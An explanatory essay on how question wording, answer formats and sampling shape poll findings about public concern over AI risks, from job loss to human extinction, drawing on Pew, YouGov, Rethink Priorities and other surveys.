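# How survey design shapes which AI risks the public and policymakers treat as salient

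## How polls on AI risk are made

In polls on AI risk, researchers ask a sample of people what harm they expect from artificial intelligence, how much it worries them and what governments or companies should do about it. Universities, news organisations, commercial polling firms and campaign groups run these polls, and politicians and AI companies cite the results. The percentages vary a great deal from one poll to the next. Some of the variation is real change over time, and some comes from who happens to answer. A large part can come from elicitation, which is how researchers draw out answers through the wording, format and placement of a question and the answers on offer.

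Many of the harms in these polls are familiar. People can lose jobs to automation, criminals can clone a voice to defraud someone's parents, a hiring program can rank applicants unfairly by race or sex (bias), and anyone can fill a news feed with convincing falsehoods (misinformation). Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or similar irreversible harm. That could happen through misuse, such as a terrorist group using a model to help build a pathogen, or through the system's own actions. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human wishes in ways that people cannot stop or correct. The two overlap, but either can happen without the other. Most respondents have experienced fraud or layoffs, or know someone who has. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so answers about it probably depend more on what the question brings to mind.

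### Awareness, concern and salience

News reports often conflate measurements of awareness, concern and salience. Awareness is whether, and how much, a person has heard about a risk. Concern is the worry a person expresses once a pollster has raised the subject. In September 2026, for example, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac University that they were somewhat or very concerned about AI threatening human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites this figure as a sign of how widespread the worry is. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight a person gives it relative to other issues. Someone can know about a risk and tell an interviewer that it is very worrying, yet rarely think about it otherwise.

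The usual measure of salience is a question that George Gallup devised in the 1930s: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer this open question in their own words, and coders sort the replies afterwards. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) tested how much the wording matters in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*. In September 2009, with the American economy in serious trouble, they gave four versions of the question to random groups within a national sample of 906 adults. In this design, called a split-ballot experiment, random assignment makes the groups alike apart from chance differences, so any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must come from the version of the question.

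When the question was about the country today, 49% of respondents named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. When it was about the world today, the figures were 32% and 7%, and when it was about the world in the future, they were 21% and 14%. A fourth group was asked to name the most serious problem the world would face in the future "if nothing is done to stop it". In that group, the environment was the most common answer, at 25%, and 10% named the economy. A telephone survey that November found a similar rise for the environment, from 2% to 21%.

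None of the four versions mentions the environment, so the rise can't come from ordinary prompting. The versions differ in the place and period they ask about and in what they assume about remedies. The traditional wording almost automatically excludes threats that people see as global, in the future and perhaps avoidable, which is how many would describe catastrophic risk from AI. That wording is still a fair measure of what people want dealt with now. In *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, Geer (1991) tested experimentally whether open answers reflect people's important concerns and concluded that on balance they do. But a low score on one open question is weak evidence that people give an issue no priority.

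### How a respondent arrives at an answer

A respondent has to understand the question, recall something relevant, form a judgement and match it to one of the available answers. The wording of the question can affect any of these steps.

Respondents misunderstand questions more often than question writers expect. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes a study of television habits that asked what "proportion" of their viewing time people spent on news. Very few respondents knew what the word meant, and only one out of 246 knew how to work it out. "Artificial intelligence" is much vaguer than "proportion". It can mean a chatbot, a face-recognition camera or a self-driving car, and experts disagree about what else it covers. The breadth of a category also affects answers. *Writing Survey Questions*, a guide by the American polling organisation Pew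 Research Center, gives an example from January 2002. Half of a sample were asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. The other half were offered "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", and 52% chose it.

At the recall step, few people have a settled opinion about AI and human survival. They base their answers on what comes to mind in a few seconds, which earlier questions influence. In a December 2008 Pew survey, 88% of Americans who had just rated George W. Bush's performance as president said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going, compared with 78% of those who weren't asked to rate it immediately beforehand. Asking ten questions about AI dangers before a general question about AI may have a similar effect, which is why pollsters put open questions near the start.

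People's answers depend on which considerations the question mentions. In January 2003, 68% of respondents favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. Neither version is obviously neutral, since a war has costs whether or not a pollster mentions them. In a push question, the pollster goes further and argues for one answer before asking for the respondent's. It is often hard to distinguish supplying a relevant fact from arguing a case, and harder still in polls on AI policy, where most respondents know few of the facts.

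The last step, fitting the judgement to the options, can distort even factual answers. Kalton and Schuman report a telephone experiment on family income in which one group was asked whether their income was more than $5,000, then asked about rising thresholds until they said no. Another group was asked about falling thresholds, starting at $25,000, until they said yes. In the first group, 37.5% reported incomes of $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7% in the second. A respondent estimating the chance that AI will end civilisation has far less to base an answer on than someone reporting their own income.

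### Open and closed questions

In one of their classic split-ballot experiments from the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans what they would most prefer in a job. Half answered an open question, and the other half were given five options: high income, no danger of being fired, short hours, chances for advancement, and important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. All but 1% of the second group picked one of the five. Yet nearly 60% of the open answers fell outside those categories, with many people naming pleasant work, good conditions or liking the job. On the closed form, 59.1% chose accomplishment, while 21.3% gave its nearest equivalent on the open form. For advancement, the figures were 17.2% and 1.8%.

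Schuman and Presser thought the original list was bad, so they wrote a new one from the answers people had volunteered. It still covered only 58% of the open replies, and the shares for the common categories still differed between the open and closed forms. They did not conclude that open questions are more accurate. Kalton and Schuman report indirect evidence that the closed answers sometimes classified people more accurately. An open question records what people think to mention, and they may leave out something they care about because it seems too obvious or because they take the question to be about something else.

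The Pew Research Center repeated the comparison just after the 2008 presidential election, in *High Marks for the Campaign, a High Bar for Obama* (2008). It asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote. Of those given a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who had to come up with their own answer. Voters with the list could also name something else, and 8% did, while 43% of those without a list gave an answer that was not one of the five.

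Listing an issue as an answer option raises the share of respondents who choose it, and leaving it off can reduce that share to nearly zero, even when respondents may add their own answer. People take the list as a sign of what kind of answer the pollster wants. A closed question about national problems that omits AI will therefore understate how many people would have named it. One that includes AI will probably give a higher figure than an open question would, and which error is larger depends on the list.

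### Agreement and invented opinions

Many polls present a statement and ask whether people agree. Schuman and Presser tested this format with the statement that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and with the reverse statement, that social conditions are more to blame. If people answered by content alone, the share agreeing with the first should have equalled the share disagreeing with the second. But 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second, so a good number of people would have agreed with either. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. Pew Research Center notes that it is stronger among people with less education or less information about the subject, and when an interviewer is present. The usual remedy is a forced choice, in which respondents pick between two opposing statements.

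Some survey answers are non-attitudes, made up on the spot by people who had no view before the question came. Schuman and Presser asked about two pieces of proposed legislation so obscure that few respondents, if any, could have heard of them, and 30% still gave an opinion. When the choices included an explicit "no opinion", 10% or fewer gave one. Other researchers got similar results with an invented issue. Asking first whether the person has an opinion typically raises the "don't know" share by 20 to 25 percentage points, less on very familiar topics and more on unfamiliar ones.

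This evidence is not enough to dismiss polls about obscure AI legislation. Offering a "no opinion" option mostly changed how many people seemed to have a view. Once Schuman and Presser excluded the "don't knows", the balance of opinion among the remaining respondents was in most cases about the same with or without that option.

Researchers can check some factual answers, such as whether someone voted, against records, but no record exists of what a person really thinks about AI. A split-ballot experiment can therefore show that two wordings give different answers without showing which is right. For this reason, experienced analysts trust a single percentage less than comparisons between groups or over time that use the same wording, because they assume the effect of the wording cancels out. That assumption is usually reasonable, but it sometimes fails. In the job experiment, men appeared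 to value pay and advancement more than women did, but only on the closed form.

### Who answers

A well-worded question can still give a wrong figure if the people who answer it don't represent the population. For a probability sample, researchers select people at random from the population, and each person's chance of selection is known. Pew, for instance, draws home addresses from a national list and invites people by post to join a panel. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed themselves up, often through online advertisements that promise money or rewards. The pollster then weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education.

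In December 2023 a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, drawn from an opt-in panel, reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) recounts that the finding made international news and was almost certainly wrong. In January 2024 Pew asked 5,140 adults on its random panel the identically worded question, and 3% of those under 30 agreed, the same share as in every other age group. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* attributes the gap to bogus respondents, who click through surveys quickly to collect the reward and tend to say yes to everything. In an earlier opt-in survey, 12% of respondents who gave their age as under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

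Bogus respondents distort estimates of rare opinions most. Suppose a fifth of the "young adults" in a sample are bogus and nine in ten of those tick "agree" whatever the statement. A belief that 3% of real young adults hold will then come out at about 20% (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 90 = 20.4), nearly seven times the true figure. A belief that half of them hold will come out at 58%, which is 8 points too high. That is a bad error, but it leaves the general picture intact.

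An opt-in poll may measure fairly well whether Americans in general are worried about AI. It is poor at measuring how many are certain that AI will kill everyone, or would support violence to stop it, and worse still at breaking such a figure down by age. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, its vice president of methods, Courtney Kennedy, similarly says that opt-in polls can match random ones on the views of all adults but go wrong on young adults and on rare behaviours and beliefs. Kennedy adds that fraudsters now use AI to fill in opt-in surveys in bulk. In Kennedy's hypothetical example, someone running five bot accounts could make $30,000 a month that way, compared with $22 for cheating on Pew's panel. Random selection does not guarantee a good poll either, since some probability-based election polls have been far off because of bad weighting.

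### The main pollsters

Nine organisations produce most of the American figures that come up in arguments about AI risk.

| Producer | Sponsor | Sampling | Typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Non-profit; main funder is The Pew Charitable Trusts | Random; panel recruited by post | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? |
| Gallup | Polling firm, here with Bentley University | Random; own panel | Does AI do more harm or more good? |
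| Quinnipiac | Quinnipiac University | Random; landline and mobile numbers | How concerned about AI threatening human survival? |
| AP-NORC | Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago | Random; own panel | How much have you heard or read about AI? |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | University of Pennsylvania | Random; online panel | Is AI's effect good or bad on balance? |
| Ipsos | Polling firm, here for ABC News and *The Washington Post* | Random; KnowledgePanel | Is AI good or bad for society? |
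| YouGov | Polling firm with media clients such as *The Economist* | Opt-in panel, weighted | How concerned about AI ending the human race? |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | Advocacy group for stricter AI policy | Opt-in, often through YouGov | Do you support this policy? |
| Rethink Priorities | Research non-profit | Opt-in online samples, weighted | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? |

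The five 2026 surveys that Roser charts, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, each had between about 1,300 and 3,500 respondents. Samples of that size have a margin of error of roughly two or three points either way. News reports print this margin, but it covers only chance error in sampling. It doesn't include the effects of question wording, which reached 20 points or more in the experiments above.

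The table also shows that pollsters with random samples ask mostly about AI in general, while much of the detailed questioning on extinction and particular safety policies comes from opt-in samples, some of it from an organisation with a position to advance. An interested sponsor doesn't make a result false. Schuman dealt with such a sponsor as director of the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center, when a medical research society wanted a survey on the use of pound animals in experiments. Schuman agreed on condition that an opponent of the practice help write the questionnaire. The two sides settled most of the wording, and where they could not, Schuman ran both versions as a split-ballot experiment. The wording made little difference in one case but clearly affected the results in the other, and the parties had to decide how to report that.

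Schuman (2012) tells this story in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"* while warning against two opposite mistakes. One is "survey fundamentalism", which takes a percentage as a literal picture of public opinion, and the other is "survey cynicism", which holds that polls are worthless because a pollster can get any result by clever wording. The pound-animal survey counts against the cynics, since one of the two disputed wordings hardly mattered.

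### What surveys asked up to 2023

The fullest collection of AI survey questions is AI SHARE, a database that researchers at Purdue University built with colleagues elsewhere. It holds 1,872 English-language questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. Dreksler, Law and colleagues used it for *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview published in January 2025 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Their figures come from the 189 studies of the general public, which include few commercial polls because the great majority are academic papers.

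Sampling was generally weak. Of the 112 studies counted, 18% used probability samples, 39% recruited people online and made some adjustment so the sample would resemble the population, and 43% recruited online with no adjustment.

Of the questions, 88% were about what people know or believe about AI, 7% about what they do and 4% about what they feel. Most asked about AI in general, and the next largest group asked about its use in a particular field. Many surveys assumed, without checking, that respondents knew what AI was, which is when non-attitudes are most likely. Dreksler and colleagues sort the wider literature into six themes, which are background knowledge and use, general attitudes, risks and benefits, regulation, particular applications, and differences between groups. They have no separate theme for how AI ranks against issues such as inflation, health care or war. Up to 2023,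 researchers mostly recorded what people think of AI when the subject is raised for them, and Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running American survey that had tracked these opinions.

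## Three views of what the polls show

Readers of these polls draw three conclusions about public concern over catastrophic risk. Some think the polls exaggerate it, because asking about human extinction suggests the idea to respondents. Others think the polls understate it, because most questions are about harms already under way and readers mistake a low ranking for indifference. Still others think wording affects the size of a majority but seldom which side has it. These aren't fixed camps, and Rethink Priorities, a research non-profit, has published evidence that supports all three views.

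### The case that polls exaggerate the fear

The best-known complaint of this kind is about a survey by the research group AI Impacts of people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. It asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and half of the 2,778 respondents said 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people invited, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he did so because many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich argued that almost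 any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

Asking people to assume something is a normal way to study a risk, but any report of their answers has to include the assumption. Suppose a researcher thinks a certain kind of machine has an even chance of ever existing, and puts the chance of extinction at 10% if it does and zero if it doesn't. The researcher's overall estimate is 5%, so a report that gives the 10% figure without the condition doubles it.

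Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, since nobody asked them to justify their predictions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction and was vague about what the imagined AI could do and when. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation. Mitchell noted that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and suspected that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

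Critics also objected that AI Impacts has had funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, answered that at least one survey should find out whether AI researchers share that concern, and mentioned having written one of the best pieces on the arguments against it. That is a reasonable reply to a charge of bias, but it doesn't address Dietterich's objection to the built-in assumption, which would apply no matter who funded the survey.

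In polls of the general public, the worry is more that the questions may suggest concerns to respondents. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI. But 31% were concerned about a worldwide inability to have children, 25% about an alien invasion, and one in ten about all nine causes. Earlier in the questionnaire, before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned, compared with 66% for nuclear weapons alone. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, since anyone worried about nuclear weapons ending the human race is worried about it ending. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general event that includes it.

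Films may shape people's views of AI risk before they are surveyed. Eileen Yam, who directs science and society research at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in September 2025 that a notable share of people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. She said that people "have been primed culturally" about AI in a way they never were about smartphones. Fears that come from films may be shallow, but respondents raised them in open answers, without prompting from Pew's wording.

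Rethink Priorities pointed out that the word "concerned" is ambiguous, since someone asked how concerned they are about AI ending the human race might answer with how probable they think it is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. In April 2023 it asked 2,444 American adults how much they worried in daily life about any negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot. Headline writers tend to choose the most emotional reading. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a Politico poll as showing that most Americans accept that AI could destroy humanity, which people can believe without being terrified.

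Some sponsors want the public to be more alarmed, and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is open about this. Its September 2024 press release, *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, described the group's mission as filling the need for an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" on AI. AIPI planned to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and press them to act, with a focus on preventing catastrophe. These aims give it a reason to prefer questions that produce worried answers, so its questionnaires deserve close reading.

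### The quarrel over the Blue Rose poll

In 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, made a detailed accusation of slanted polling against Blue Rose Research, the firm of political consultant David Shor. Blue Rose's slide deck *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. Its last results slide reports how much different campaign videos raise support for Democrats. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* concluded from this that the whole deck was party messaging.

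ITIF's main example was a forced choice about what the government should put first. One option was help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits what tech companies can earn from it. The other was incentives for the companies, even if they profit "while eliminating jobs in the US". Helping workers was chosen by 58% of respondents and incentives for companies by 20%, while 22% were not sure. ITIF objected that the question assumes a conflict between workers and companies, when a large economic literature finds that productive technology raises living standards broadly. The objection seems right, since respondents could not choose a policy that was good for both. But when ITIF quoted the second option, it left out the best argument for it, the words about innovating so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world".

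The other dispute was about two figures. Blue Rose asked whether AI would be mostly beneficial or mostly harmful to people if it became more intelligent than humans, and 69% said harmful. It also asked whether people were generally optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of AI, and respondents split 44% to 41%. ITIF accused the firm of leading with the 69%, "a science-fiction hypothetical", and burying the near-even split, which "reflects actual public sentiment". The slides don't support this accusation, because both results are on the same slide, under a heading that begins "Americans aren't wholly anti-AI", and neither is in the opening summary. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* led with the choice between workers and companies and omitted the 69%.

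The two figures are also compatible. If the same people answered both questions, at least 13% (69 + 44 − 100) were optimistic about AI's development and also expected an AI smarter than humans to do harm. Someone can like how AI is developing without wanting it to become smarter than humans. The question about harm is hypothetical because any question about a catastrophe that hasn't happened must be.

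ITIF also said that Blue Rose primed people with talk of an economy "already rigged for the elite", but that phrase comes from the summary Blue Rose wrote for its readers. The survey question asked whether things in America are rigged or mostly fair, and 64% chose rigged. Blue Rose asked that question in December 2025, separately from its AI surveys in January and March. ITIF has a better case against a campaign script claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, a figure ITIF says has no credible basis. But Blue Rose used such scripts to test persuasion, and they have no bearing on the 69%. ITIF accepts that public anxiety about AI is real.

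### The case that polls understate it

The same slides also illustrate the opposite complaint. Blue Rose Research asked respondents about six concerns, all related to work: the lack of a government plan for job losses, prospects for young people, the loss of entire industries, lower wages, and two versions of losing a job in the family. As many as 79% were concerned about the first two. Anyone whose main fear was loss of control had no way to register it. A list like this would make jobs appear to dominate public worry about AI whether or not they do.

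Some pollsters have turned to open questions for this reason. For *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had 1,087 American adults speak their answers into a microphone. The firm argues that multiple-choice questions flatten people's concerns and ambivalence "into a single data point".

Open questions also have a limit, because people can't name a danger they have never heard discussed. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants more people to know about extinction risks, asks about 300 Americans at a time to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Its *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 7% mentioned AI, robots or computers in December 2022 and 24% did in the latest of four surveys. Such a quick rise would be surprising if most of those who left AI out in 2022 had considered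 the danger and dismissed it, so many had probably not come across it. The group calls its method rough and says some participants plainly don't take the questions seriously.

Campaigners may be making people less likely to mention loss of control over AI unprompted. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) proposes that people who want AI regulation should talk less about catastrophe and more about nearer harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. That may be good politics, but if campaigners follow the advice, the public will hear less about loss of control, and fewer people will mention it in later polls with open questions.

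Holders of this view also object to treating a low ranking as a sign of low concern. In *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that puts AI at the top of its list of world problems, acknowledged that AI and pandemics ranked below some of the other threats among YouGov's nine, "but many people do seem to have serious concerns about them". It found the 46% surprisingly high and wondered whether it could now worry less about sounding like science fiction. A 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities notes that people who reject that comparison may still think AI is "a large concern in absolute terms".

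80,000 Hours took the 46% "at face value", though, and the other side distrusts prompted figures like this one. The argument about rankings corrects a misreading, but it can't show that the absolute level of concern is real.

Another view is that AI will become more salient as its effects grow. AIPI implied this when it wrote that AI was less salient than other political issues because its effects had so far been moderate. Lakshya Jain, director of political data at the magazine The Argument, read its poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June 2026 in much the same way. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of voters said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after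 which opinion can move fast. Jain compared AI to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but gave little sign of how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened.

That is plausible, but voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than voters overall to name it as a top issue. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and did name it, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of voters overall. Either the people who expected extinction feel they can do nothing about it, or many of them didn't mean "likely" very seriously.

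### The case that wording seldom changes the direction

Roser expected wording to matter a lot and was surprised to find more Americans negative than positive about AI in all five surveys mentioned earlier. YouGov tested three descriptions of a proposed six-month pause in AI development and found majority support each time. It concluded that wording seemed "to have little effect here", but added that this applied only to the wordings it had tested.

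Rethink Priorities then made the pause question harder to agree with. It told people that "some" technology leaders, rather than YouGov's figure of more than 1,000, had signed the open letter calling for a pause, and added that others disagreed. Support fell to 51%, with 25% opposed. Rethink called this support "robust across different framings and surveys". Rethink also estimated that 70% favoured a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 21% against. Monmouth University had asked nearly the same question three months earlier and found 55% in favour and 41% against. Fifteen points is a big difference in support, but a legislator could have learned from either poll that more people favoured the agency than opposed it.

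It isn't always clear why polls give different results. Rethink Priorities found that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm. Monmouth had found 9% and 41%, with most of the rest expecting equal amounts. Rethink had offered more gradations between good and harm, and Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind. Rethink could not say which difference mattered. Similarly, the Blue Rose slides show the 44% to 41% split next to a second question, about AI's long-term impact on society as a whole, on which 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Pessimism was about the same on both questions, but optimism was less than half as high on the second.

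On other subjects, wording can turn majority support into minority support. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, reported that 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants, but only 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. Politicians have fought over those two phrases for years, and each is now associated with one side. The vocabulary of AI policy may not be partisan in this way yet. If it becomes so, the stability that Roser and Rethink found in polls about AI may not last.

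The same Rethink Priorities poll report cautions that, because the subject is complicated and new to most people, researchers still had to make sure their questions drew out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions" (the non-attitudes described earlier). Pseudo-opinions can also produce consistent results. If people with no opinion lean towards caution whenever something sounds risky, every reasonable wording will produce a cautious majority, and few of the people in it will have had a view before the poll.

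### Where the views conflict

One disagreement is over whether naming a risk creates the concern. YouGov tested part of this in 2023. In its first poll, of 20,810 adults, the question about AI ending the human race came after one on whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". After complaints, YouGov ran the poll of 1,000 citizens without those earlier questions and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible. Concern was 46% both times, so the earlier questions had not created it. But both polls still named AI as a possible cause of extinction, and changing the question order cannot remove the effect of that. The 25% who were concerned about an alien invasion give some idea of how much concern merely naming a threat can produce.

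The views also conflict on whether stated probabilities mean anything. In YouGov's poll, which set no time limit, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Later the same month, Rethink Priorities estimated that 9% thought this at least moderately likely within ten years and 22% within fifty. People evidently respond to the time frame, which suggests they are giving the question some thought. But when the Existential Risk Observatory asked for a probability of extinction, many people who saw no extinction risk from AI still gave a number, sometimes a high one.

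Rethink Priorities thought some respondents might also play down their belief in the risk of extinction for fear of seeming "unhinged", while others might exaggerate it to avoid seeming naive. So it asked respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction within ten years at least moderately likely. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, both above the 9% who said so themselves. The gap could mean that some respondents hid their belief, but it could equally mean that people are bad at guessing what others think. Rethink Priorities had no way to tell which.

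The two sides accept the same figures on how AI ranks against other risks but interpret them differently. AI came fifth of nine in YouGov's measure of concern. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI, the lowest share of the five named threats, and 42% chose nuclear war. Those who think polls exaggerate fear of AI conclude that the worry fades when people weigh it against other risks. Those who think polls understate it correctly reply that a person can rank nuclear war first and still find AI frightening, which a question allowing only one answer can't detect.

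Comparisons between AI risks have a similar problem. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill said that Americans had significant concerns about AI threatening humans but were "much more worried" about people using it to harm others. Harm by people ranges from fraud to a manufactured pandemic, so some of the greater worry may be about catastrophic risk, and the comparison doesn't show that Americans put catastrophe second.

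Finally, support for SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, held up when voters heard both sides, but opposition was far higher when an opponent alone wrote the description. The bill would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. In September 2024, after critics had attacked its earlier polls, AIPI wrote a questionnaire on the bill with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. The question gave both supporters' and opponents' arguments, and 62% of likely voters supported the bill while 25% opposed it. A Chamber of Commerce poll had found 46% opposed. A Democratic strategist quoted by The American Prospect called the Chamber's question a push question, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

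## Open questions and option lists

Researchers could test whether naming AI creates concern by comparing polls like YouGov's with surveys that ask about human extinction and leave respondents to think of the causes.

### Asking about extinction without naming AI

The longest series of this kind is in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The group asks respondents to "list three events, in order of probability", that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years". It counts only those who mention AI as aware of the risk. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" doesn't. Respondents are adults who live in the US and speak fluent English, recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies.

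The share naming AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. Each of the five surveys had about 300 respondents, so a change must reach roughly 5 to 7 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise from 12% to 15% could easily be noise, but the rise from 24% to 34% probably isn't. The Observatory puts less weight on the 34% by itself than on the trend, which it thinks may come from faster AI progress and a summer of news about rogue AI.

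The news explanation is plausible, because news items changed many participants' answers in the Observatory's early surveys. Participants answered the question, read or watched one item about extinction from AI, and answered again. (The trend uses only their first answers.) The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* (2023) describes the April 2023 round, in which seven groups of 50 Americans each saw a different item. The share who then added AI to their lists or moved it higher ranged from about 30% for the Fox News item to 52% for the one from *The Economist*. *Paper summary*, a post about the first round of ten surveys with American and Dutch participants, gives a range of 26% to 64%.

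Participants could probably guess what result the researchers wanted, and nobody checked how long the effect lasted. Still, if a single article can have this effect, answers to an open question must depend a good deal on that week's news. The April 2023 participants also rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10, and the average rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. Because the first rating question had already named AI, that rise shows the effect of the news item, not of naming AI.

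"Awareness" is a misleading word for what the Existential Risk Observatory measures. Someone can know the argument that AI might kill everyone and still list only nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic, and the Observatory would count that person as unaware. When readers of its December 2025 results raised this problem, the Observatory agreed in principle but doubted it mattered much, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction.

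A British survey casts some doubt on that reply. Rethink Priorities (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain, also through Prolific, to list three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years. The overwhelming majority gave three. This shows that people can easily list three without mentioning AI, though it doesn't prove that anyone worries about all three.

Rethink used a language model to sort the answers into 20 categories, and researchers checked the sorting by hand. Rethink then weighted the results to match British adults on age, sex, ethnicity, region, education and vote. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42%, pandemics at 37%, cosmic events such as asteroids at 25%, natural disasters at 10% and AI at 9%. The order depends partly on how the researchers drew the categories. When they combined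 weapons of mass destruction with war in general, the total was 75%, compared with 65% for all environmental causes combined.

Three months earlier, the Observatory had found that 15% of American participants named AI. The countries and coding rules differ; Rethink Priorities' AI category covered robots and artificial intelligence but not computers. Weighting could also matter, because people who sign up for online studies may follow technology more closely than most. Rethink notes that in the Observatory's first study, 11% of Dutch participants named AI, compared with 7% of Americans, so some of the gap may reflect differences between countries.

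### Supplying the names

In 2023, YouGov had asked the British public a closed version of the question, letting respondents pick up to three causes of extinction from a list. Seventeen percent picked AI, nearly twice the 9% who later named it unprompted in Rethink's survey. YouGov's respondents chose only about two causes each, which should have pushed every percentage down. The percentages were lower for climate change (38% on the list, 58% on the open question) and pandemics (29% and 37%), but higher for AI.

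Rethink Priorities suggested two possible reasons and called both speculative. People may not think of AI by themselves but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may already be concerned about AI but not mention it for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on the list shows them that it is an acceptable answer. The list would add to people's concern only in the first case.

But AI wasn't the only cause that did better on the list. Nuclear war got 55%, compared with 42% for weapons of mass destruction on the open question, probably because many people wrote simply "war", which Rethink counted separately. People with the same thought would tick "nuclear war" if it was the closest option. Some of the rise for AI could have the same explanation. A person who had "technology" in mind would not count towards Rethink's 9% but might well tick a box for robots and AI.

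In the American figures, a smaller share of respondents chose AI from a list than named it without one. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 citizens 11 possible causes of human extinction and asked them to "select up to three" that were most likely. Nuclear war got 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26% and an asteroid 22%. "Robots / artificial intelligence" was fifth with 16%, one point ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis. Four months later, 24% of the Observatory's respondents named AI without a list.

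Part of the difference comes from how many answers people gave. The percentages in YouGov's poll add up to 208, so the average respondent chose about two causes. If everyone had chosen three and AI had gained in proportion, it would have reached 23%, almost the same as the Observatory's figure. This adjustment is crude because people's third choices may not resemble their first two.

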